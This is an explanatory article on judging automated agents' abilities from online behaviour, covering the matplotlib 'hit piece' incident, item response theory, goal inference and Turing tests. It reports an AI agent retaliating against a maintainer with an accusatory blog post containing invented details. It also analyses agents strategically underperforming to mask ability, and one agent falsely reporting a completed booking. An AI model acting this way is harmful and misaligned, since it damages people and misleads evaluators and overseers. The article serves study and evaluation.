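# Estimating the cognitive capacities of automated agents from their online behaviour

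## What does it mean to estimate an agent's ability from its online behaviour?

Automated agents are programs that act online without a person choosing each action. They post on forums, edit shared code, play games and trade, mostly in places that people use too. Older, simpler agents follow scripts and are called bots, while many newer ones run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Estimating an agent's ability from its online behaviour means judging how capable it is from what it does there, without giving it a test. Moderators, game operators and people whom an agent has attacked may want such an estimate, but they usually can't access the program itself. In 2013, before agents ran on language models, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo asked whether an observer could measure the intelligence of both people and bots from the records they leave online.

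### One account, five questions

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library for the programming language Python. It did so on GitHub, where programmers keep code and discuss changes to it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request because the project requires a human behind every contribution. The account then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described how little an outsider could establish about the post's author at that point. Anyone could read the account's posts, code and description of itself, but its owner, model and instructions were not public.

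An observer of such an account might want to know whether it is automated, how autonomous it is, which model runs it, what goals its behaviour serves and how capable it is. These are separate questions, though an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

In this case, it was easy to tell that the account was automated. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the dispute soon after it began, noticed crustacean emoji on the profile, which pointed to OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh later plotted the account's public activity in a post that the AI Incident Database lists as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He found that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break, at regular intervals day and night, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, but such regularity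 isn't evidence of ability, since a script that posts the temperature every hour would be even more regular.

Autonomy, meaning how far an agent's actions are its own and not those of a person directing it step by step, was much harder to establish. The 59 hours of activity could have happened with or without an order to attack. The operator eventually came forward, anonymously, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it went up. Based on that testimony, which nobody could verify, and the activity data, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI, according to the follow-up post in the AI Incident Database. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that no single post can ever show whether an agent acted on its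 own, because an operator could have written a private instruction that produces the same post. Even knowing whether the agent acted on its own would not establish its ability, since an agent can fail without anyone directing it, and a weak agent can post a brilliant reply that a person dictated.

The agent's operator reported switching between models from several companies so that no one company would see everything the agent did.

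The goal stated in the profile was to improve open-source research software. The configuration file that the operator released, which OpenClaw names SOUL.md, also contained the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". *Position* (2026), a paper on the behavioural testing of agents, uses the term policy inference for inferring the objectives, constraints or rules of thumb behind a chain of actions, and warns that human readings of such chains are slow and subjective. Goals and ability can also be competing explanations for the same behaviour. An agent that never trades, for example, may be unable to trade or may have no reason to.

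The code is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Shambaugh had found the speed improvement himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers had then left the task open as an exercise for beginners. So the request was evidence that the agent could carry out a change somebody else had worked out, but not that it could find one. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth accepting from anyone. The blog post is better evidence, though of a different ability. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's record and written two pieces of about a thousand words each, faster than a person could, with invented details among the facts. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. Readers of the same text disagreed about how much ability it showed. Shambaugh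 thought the piece was well crafted, while a reader commenting under his first post thought it was a generic call-out with the names filled in.

### What acts, and what counts as ability

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes an agent that receives an instruction from a user, observes the current state of, for example, a web page, reasons about the next step, picks an action, carries it out through a tool and uses the result in its next decision. Web agents search, click, scroll and fill in forms, guided by screenshots or by the text underlying the page. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes agents from fixed automation scripts by this loop, since a script does not revise its behaviour when its observations change. The website receives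 the agent's clicks, posts and requests with their timing, but not the reasoning between them.

The harness is the software that runs the loop. It shows the model its surroundings, executes the model's actions and returns the results. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model together. Studies disagree about how much the harness matters. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks in one harness and 70% in another, while the model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and then repeated the same combinations unchanged, which few earlier studies had done. Changing the harness altered about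 as many task outcomes as running the same agent a second time. Where their data could bound the difference between two harnesses, the bound was 2 to 5 points. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The harness therefore often matters little but occasionally matters a great deal, and an outsider who has identified the model still won't know which is true of the agent they are observing.

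*Ability* here means what an agent can do when it tries, across tasks of a given kind and difficulty. Other writers call this "capability" or "cognitive capacity". The first part of the definition draws on a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts: a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The second part, breadth across tasks, draws on Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), which defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The book adds that an ability may be necessary for a task without being enough for it, as spatial ability is for driving.

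*Performance* is what the agent did on a given occasion. Ability is hard to estimate from performance because it concerns what the agent would do, and an observer sees only what it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, states that a single success or failure does not establish whether an agent has a capacity. Its example is a test of whether a model understands that someone else holds a false belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. A researcher with access to the model can check those probabilities, but a forum moderator cannot.

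*Humanness* is how closely behaviour resembles a person's, regardless of the ability behind it. The same textbook describes two opposite mistakes that come from confusing humanness with ability. One is inferring human qualities too readily from fluent output. The other is dismissing a capacity because it takes a non-human form, a mistake the primatologist Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial".

### Hernández-Orallo's question

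By 2013 researchers had begun to predict personality traits from social-network profiles, always assuming that each user was a person. Hernández-Orallo (2013) dropped that assumption in *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* and asked whether the intelligence of humans and bots in a social network or a game could be measured by observation alone, with no interactive test. A profile here is a site's record of what a user does, says, likes and buys, and of the user's friends. Hernández-Orallo observed that we associate intelligence with what someone can do, but often infer it from what they have done. An *observational estimate* is an estimate of ability made from behaviour that the observer did not set as a test.

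Shared virtual environments suit the question because they hide bodies, so humans and bots can take part on similar terms, and because they record nearly everything, so an observer can analyse it afterwards. Shambaugh's reconstruction of the 59 hours depended on such records, but it was limited because GitHub logged only what the agent did on GitHub, not what passed between the agent and its operator.

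Existing tests have drawbacks for this purpose. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human; the BotPrize competition applied the idea to video games. Hernández-Orallo granted that human judges are flexible, but they are expensive, they ultimately measure humanness, and the subject may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, need no judges, but they interrupt the user and test skills such as reading distorted letters, which have little to do with intelligence.

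Even IQ tests, which are designed to measure ability, can mislead when a machine takes them. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a 2003 undergraduate project that produced a program of about 960 lines with a list of 25,143 words. The program recognised a few common question formats, chiefly number or letter series with a gap and words lacking a prefix or suffix, and did no better than random guessing on everything else. Over twelve tests it averaged 96, with scores from 59 to 112.5, where the human average is about 100. Its makers reasonably did not think it intelligent. People who are good at completing series tend to have high general ability, but this program had none. Any cue that researchers have checked only on people, whether in a profile or an examination, may therefore lose its meaning when a machine produces it.

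Hernández-Orallo's preferred alternative was universal psychometrics, which aims to measure the cognitive abilities of humans, animals and machines on common principles. Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2022, the date of the repository copy; the report itself is older) extend it to any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. It would centre on a universal test, which gives every subject the same tasks but adapts the interface. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, conclude that such a test has to adapt to its subject, because it amounts to a search for the configuration in which that subject does best. Since no standard population of machines exists to calibrate against, the difficulty of a task has to be derived from the task itself, using a mathematical measure of its complexity.

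An early trial compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. Hernández-Orallo himself acknowledged that the scores made sense within each group but much less sense between the two groups, which was the more important comparison. Ability is harder to measure the less the examiner knows about the subject, so an anonymous online account is close to the hardest case.

Even a good universal test would not show how to estimate ability from profiles, since somebody would still have to administer it. Games come closest to an unobtrusive test because they already keep score, but intelligence shows in results over a variety of games rather than in one, and social networks have no score. That left profiles and logs as the evidence. Any method for interpreting them would need reference cases, meaning some humans and bots whose ability other tests had already established.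 Such tests existed for humans, but Hernández-Orallo wrote that the evaluation of machines was still in its infancy.

Hernández-Orallo foresaw modest, practical uses. Someone putting together a mixed team of people and bots could choose members and assign tasks by estimated ability, and a game could form sides of equal strength. Even failure would help to explain why some predictors work only for humans. The note ends by predicting that interest in such estimates would probably grow as bots approached human intelligence and eventually passed it. The prediction covers only interest in the estimates. Hernández-Orallo declined to assess whether the method would work, listed ways in which profiles mislead, and closed by describing it as a secondary scenario, if an interesting one. The arrival of very capable agents is therefore not enough to confirm the prediction, which would require evidence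 that people seek estimates of ability in particular, and not just ways to tell bots from humans.

### Watching, probing and testing

An observer can get evidence about an agent by watching it, questioning it or testing it formally. These methods differ mainly in who chooses the tasks. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, want researchers to study agents much as they study animals, through systematic observation and interventions designed to test a hypothesis.

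In passive observation, the observer watches whatever the agent happens to do. This takes little effort, does not alert the agent, and shows it working on real tasks. But the observer seldom knows how many attempts lie behind a visible success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in three attempts out of four. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is over 98%. Someone who reads a single good post therefore cannot tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one that discarded its failures. The reader also cannot always tell whether a reported success happened. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Zerhoudi and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked mentions of 47 capabilities by more than 18,000 agents on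 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could follow how the mentions spread, but could not tell whether an agent that mentioned a capability could use it.

Probing gives the observer some control. Matplotlib's rule already contains a probe, since it requires the human behind a contribution to be able to demonstrate understanding of it. A maintainer could have asked the Rathbun account why the speed improvement held on some machines and not on others. A good answer would have been better evidence of the agent's ability than the code, but not conclusive, because the agent might have passed the question on to its operator.

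In a formal test, the tester controls or records what a passive observer has to guess. The tester defines the task and what counts as success, runs many trials, keeps a full transcript and checks the final state of the environment. Test results can also be wrong. Anthropic describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. It advises that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. A larger obstacle for an outsider is that formal testing requires having the agent itself, both model and harness, which Shambaugh never had. Even if the operator had handed everything over, a tester would still have had to find out which of the several models was running when the agent wrote the post.

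## How much can behaviour reveal about ability in principle?

Psychologists often estimate ability from test results using item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of success depends on how far the test-taker's ability exceeds the difficulty of the question. Researchers now apply these models to AI systems. The models show what an examiner has to know to interpret successes and failures, and someone who only watches an agent online rarely knows most of it.

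### Ability minus difficulty

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a common version of the theory, with two numbers for each question. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its slope. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, it succeeds 88% of the time on a question two units easier and 12% of the time on one two units harder. A steeper slope means that the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones more sharply.

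The difficulty of each question is normally estimated from other test-takers' answers. The researchers fit b and a to a table of right and wrong answers from many models, hold them fixed, and find the θ that best explains a new model's answers. This works well for people because the abilities of a human population change slowly, but AI systems change so fast that adding a few new ones can shift all the scores.

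*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by getting the difficulty from the question itself, as Hernández-Orallo had recommended. Its rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions against these rubrics. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with those that five people had agreed on. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and calculating it requires no results from other models.

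Their example shows why ability is worth separating from performance. The language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered 62% of nearly 3,800 science questions correctly, giving it an estimated ability of 4.3. If the researchers had included each of the 699 hardest questions five hundred times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

An observer without a test must work out how hard the tasks were, what the agent was trying to do and how much effort it made. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so a success rate of 45% fits a weak agent on easy tasks as well as a strong agent on hard ones. Rubrics could help estimate difficulty, because anyone can apply them to a task afterwards, although those of Zhou and colleagues cover only written questions. People taking a test usually have a reason to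 do their best, but an agent online may not. An examiner can also look for the difficulty at which an agent starts to fail, while an agent that picks its own tasks may never attempt any near that level.

### What unknown effort does to an estimate

Suppose an observer sees an agent succeed on 45 of 100 tasks and knows that every task has difficulty 0 and slope 1. If the agent tried its best each time, its ability is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. If it tried on only half of the tasks, picked at random, and succeeded on 90% of those, it would also have 45 successes, but its ability would be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Sampling error is small by comparison, since with full effort it would leave the ability between about −0.6 and 0.2.

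Watching the agent do another thousand tasks of difficulty 0 would not help, because both explanations predict 45% there. Easier or harder tasks would.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Ability −0.2, always tries | Ability 2.2, tries half the time | Ability 2.2, copies the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 86% | 49% | 86% |
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 10% |

On tasks of difficulty −2, the weaker agent succeeds 86% of the time. The stronger agent would succeed on nearly all of them if it always tried, but it tries on only half, so it succeeds 49% of the time. Twenty such tasks would usually be enough to tell the two apart, since the weaker agent would succeed on about 17 and the stronger on about 10. An agent that fails half of the easy tasks but succeeds on a fair share of the hard ones probably isn't trying all the time.

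This works only because the stronger agent's effort does not depend on difficulty. If it tries on 87% of the easy tasks, 50% of the middling ones and 18% of the hard ones, its record matches the weaker agent's at every level, as in the last column. An evaluator then cannot tell the two apart from their records, however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them. To do this deliberately, the agent would have to judge difficulty well and know its own chances of success, and whether real models can underperform so consistently is an empirical question. But the same record could arise without deception, for example if an operator's spending limit makes the agent give up early on harder tasks.

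### Why success is better evidence than failure

More generally, if the agent tries on a share s of the tasks, its success rate is s multiplied by the chance from the formula. Since s cannot exceed 1, the agent's true chance of success when it tries is at least as high as the observed rate. The 45 successes therefore put ability at −0.2 or higher, give or take sampling error, however rarely the agent tried, but they set no upper limit. If the observer knew that the agent had tried on at least 80% of the tasks, the upper limit would be about 0.25. If the guaranteed share were only 50%, the limit would be 2.2, and it would rise without bound as that share fell towards 45%.

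Failure alone shows even less about ability. If the agent was trying, twenty failures in twenty attempts at difficulty 0 would put its ability below about −1.8, with 95% confidence. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's effort can't rule out any level of ability from those failures.

Success sets a lower limit on an agent's ability only if the agent achieved it by itself, the task was as hard as it looked, and the observer knows how many attempts it took. An agent of ability 0 has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 3 on a single attempt, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. A task can also be easier than it looks, as the Rathbun account's speed improvement was.

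Zhou and colleagues rate every question on three further features that can mislead. The first is how easily a guess would succeed. An agent guessing at random will get a question with four options right a quarter of the time. The second is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a familiar one. These two can make an agent look more able than it is, while the third, volume, can make it look less able. An agent that gets simple sums right 95% of the time will complete a set of ten without error only about 60% of the time, although the set takes no more mathematical ability than a single sum. Real work online often consists of many small steps, so an agent may fail a long job despite having the ability to do each part.

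### When the goal is unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent was trying to do. Without that knowledge, it is unclear which outcomes are successes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a field of computer science, try to infer goals from behaviour, normally assuming that the agent chooses well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if an observer drops that assumption and tries to infer both the goal and how well the agent chooses together. They wrote about human behaviour, but their argument applies to any agent.

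In one formal model, an agent's policy, π, is a complete rule for what it does in every situation. The policy is produced by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation according to what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and mistakes, and therefore its skill. To keep the problem as easy as possible, the model assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further watching would reveal nothing new.

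Even then, any reward function fits. For every policy and every reward function there is a planner that connects them, if only the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Scientists often deal with surplus explanations by choosing the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Three absurd pairs come out among the simplest:

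- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless. In symbols, this is (p_π, 0).
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward function R_π gives 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner p_g takes whatever scores highest at once: (p_g, R_π).
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the action that scores lowest: (−p_g, −R_π).

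These pairs are simple because each of the three needs only a few lines of code beyond π. No pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than π itself, because it has to be enough to generate π.

The pairs imply opposite levels of skill. The agent gets the best available reward at every step under (p_g, R_π) and the worst under (−p_g, −R_π). The same ambiguity affects sensible explanations, since every pair (p, R) has a negated version, (−p, −R), that produces identical behaviour. Somebody who wins nearly every chess game may be an excellent player who wants to win, or a hopeless player who wants to lose and keeps choosing moves that prevent it. The second explanation is implausible, but simplicity does not rule it out, because the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

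Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weaker part of their argument, because a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really do have goals that they pursue imperfectly. One could construct similarly absurd explanations in physics by writing the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions, and few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. But the negative twins make skill ambiguous even if the conjecture is false.

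In practice, people infer ability from behaviour by assuming something about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They are easy to make on a chess server, where nearly everyone wants to win. They are harder to make on a forum, where an account that posts inflammatory nonsense may be bad at arguing or good at provoking people.

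### Predicting a competent agent

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent is good at pursuing it, still has to infer what it would do in new circumstances from what it did in familiar ones, because ability extends to tasks that the agent has not yet faced. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can infer.

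The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility (on a scale from 0 to 1), but not the model. The central assumption, called grounding, is that the agent is right about what follows from each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is everything the observer measures, P is the real probability distribution and P̂ is the one in the agent's model. A grounded agent can still be wrong about why things happen, and therefore about what would follow if circumstances changed.

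After a given change, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Theorem 1 covers changes that fix some part of the situation at a value z. Let q(d) be the share of past cases in which z came about by itself when the agent chose d, and let m(d) be the average utility in those cases. For the remaining cases, the observer has no idea how things would have gone under z. At worst their utility would be 0, and at best it would be 1. The observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d looks better in its worst case than d* does in its best:

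q(d)·m(d) > q(d*)·m(d*) + 1 − q(d*)

If the prediction concerns only cases with a particular context c, such as patients of a certain age, m(d) becomes the average utility when c and z occur together. With r(d) for the share of cases that have both, the condition becomes

r(d)·m(d) / (r(d) + 1 − q(d)) > (r(d*)·m(d*) + 1 − q(d*)) / (r(d*) + 1 − q(d*))

The converse of the theorem also holds. If the inequality fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct two causal models that fit all the observations but lead the agent to rank the decisions differently.

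In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is favourable in 40% of patients, and among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then moves to patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure favourable. It will not necessarily prefer treatment 1 there, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is favourable. Depending on how they respond, treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%.

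These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Treatment 1's success rate could be as much as 0.4 below treatment 0's (0.4 − 0.8), and treatment 0's could be as much as 0.8 below treatment 1's (0.2 − 1.0). Two causal models can predict exactly what the observer had seen before the drug, yet differ in which treatment works better for patients on it. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%.

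With more relevant experience, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. If 90% of patients had started with favourable blood pressure, and the treatments had worked just as well among them, the range would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the earlier data.

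Bellot and colleagues assume competence here rather than infer it. Grounding means that the agent already understands the effects of its decisions, which is part of what an estimate of ability should find out. They relax the assumption a little by letting the agent's beliefs differ from the real probabilities by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, which lowers the worst cases from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Somebody watching an unknown agent is usually in a much worse position. A surprising choice in new circumstances may mean that the agent is incompetent, or that it is competent and holds a causal model that fitted all its past experience.

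### Estimating ability together with effort or goals

Researchers sometimes estimate ability together with something else they cannot observe. They succeed by assuming, or measuring separately, whatever the behaviour does not determine.

Darts is a good example because the observer sets no test. Spectators see where a dart lands but not where the player aimed, so a bad throw may come from a poor choice of target or from an unsteady hand. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera) estimates both skills, choosing a target and hitting it, from observation. A later version of the approach starts with many possible combinations of the two skills. For each combination, it calculates how likely the observed throw would be, adding up over every target the player might have aimed at. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the actual throws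 likely. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) also applies this version to baseball pitchers.

The calculation assumes that the probability of a player aiming at a target is proportional to e^(λV), where V is the score the player can expect from it, given their accuracy, and λ is their skill at choosing targets. An older method assumed that players always choose the best target, so it failed for players who did not. The newer one allows for bad choices, but it still depends on knowing the scoring rules and on the player wanting to score, so someone trying to lose would look bad at darts. The 2024 version also lets skill change from throw to throw, to account for tiredness. Letting skill change could also be useful with online accounts, since an operator may switch models partway through.

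Measurement layouts are designed for the harder case where one task needs several abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden things still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to find its way there. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

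A layout is a network of probabilities that makes this reasoning exact. The researchers list each task's demands, specify how abilities and demands combine to produce success, and then infer an agent's abilities from its results. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that the demands are observed, whereas item response theory has to estimate them.

Burden and colleagues studied 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Without knowing how the entrants worked, the researchers used results from 69 tasks to estimate each agent's navigation ability, its eyesight, any preference for left or right, and how erratic it was. Their model multiplies navigation and eyesight together because neither is useful without the other. The best entrant succeeded 99% of the time, which put its estimates for both abilities at the top of the range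 the tasks covered, so its real abilities could have been higher.

The method needs varied tasks with known demands, and someone has to work out beforehand how the abilities combine, but it does not need a population of other agents. This layout also left out effort, which is reasonable in a competition. But if an agent had held back, the missing effort would have shown up as low ability or as noise.

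Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something close to effort directly. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model actually uses:

GD = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (best result its ability allows − result of acting at random)

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using measurements that are slightly off each time. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could build 17 cm but builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. The agent that succeeded on 45% of tasks but could have succeeded on 90% would also score 0.5 if acting at random never succeeded.

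It is hard to find out what a model's ability allows. In one study, researchers gave eight models, all from early 2025 or before, each part of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well each model would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it had separately. Most of the models fell short of this, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and started building, even though it had remarked that it should probably measure again. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so anyone who had seen only the full tasks would have underestimated them.

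This method relies on the models trying harder on the parts than on the whole. An agent that held back equally on both would score 1, and its ability would look lower than it is. The model must also understand how the parts fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked this by reading the models' reasoning, which an outside observer usually cannot do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests what an agent can do before drawing conclusions about its goals, because constant failure may only mean the task is too hard.

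If the goal is also unknown, one can look for the combination of goal and skill that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), using a skill parameter much like the one for darts players. Their score measures how much better than chance the best combination predicts the agent's choices. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always turns away also scores 0.69, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly.

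Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises here in practice. With enough freedom in choosing the goal, a researcher can make any agent that never acts at random look perfectly directed towards doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the researcher specify what the agent might care about, such as where it ends up, and exclude the actions themselves. They also need to try other policies in the same environment, so the score cannot come from observation alone.

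Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. In their view, it shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, two mice compete for the same cheese. When one moves away from it, the other cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The same move could therefore reflect high or low ability, and such ambiguous moves are common in markets and games.

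Even a well-chosen model fails if the agent behaves differently when tested. Methods for inferring goals usually assume that it does not, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that without this assumption, a limited amount of behaviour may not be enough to identify the agent's objectives. It may not be enough to identify the agent's skill either, if the agent tries harder in some settings than in others.

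## Does telling bots from people measure intelligence?

Websites, game organisers and researchers have several ways to tell machines from people. Human judges can talk to an unknown partner or play against it, websites can set a CAPTCHA puzzle, and software can look for machine-like patterns in an account's history or in the way a visitor types and scrolls. Observers could also use these methods to estimate ability, but only if more able agents were consistently harder to tell from people.

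### Judging by conversation

In the Turing test, as Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and decides which is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Turing meant the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, and imagined interrogators asking about chess, mathematics or poetry.

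Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that language models could now pass the test. Their fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer version of the game. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to message length.

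GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. The short version contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with some background such as recent news. The longer version added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparison systems were GPT-4o, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human.

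| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times out of four, where guessing would give 50%. But the table is a poor ranking of ability. The persona doubled how often interrogators chose GPT-4.5 without making the model more capable, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can do many things that ELIZA cannot.

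The interrogators' questions help explain this. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or how the conversation flowed. They took a witness's ignorance as a sign of being human, and verdicts based on this were among the most accurate. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Those who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate, though few tried either. Knowing a lot about language models did not help.

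Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot fully explain a pass, because the model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is fair, and GPT-4.5's pass does show that it can at least keep up a short conversation in character. But GPT-4o's failure does not set an upper limit on any of its abilities. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so, and concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

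Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing never set a time limit for the game. They let interrogators take as long as they liked, about 14 minutes on average, and the interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. As a benchmark, the researchers also ran Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games.

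Temtsin and colleagues' own data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. When Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a fixed 15 minutes, over 396 games, interrogators judged GPT-5 with the persona to be the human in 59% of its games and Llama in 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. The instructions may matter more than the time. Temtsin and colleagues told their model, which was also older, to answer in formal language, whereas the persona used slang.

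The medium also matters, because a voice can give a system away however good its answers are. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse by voice. Listeners took human speakers for human 87% of the time in English, but no system more than 38% of the time. They took Claude Sonnet 4 for human in 23% of English cases and in none of the Chinese ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but a model still passed in written Finnish. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

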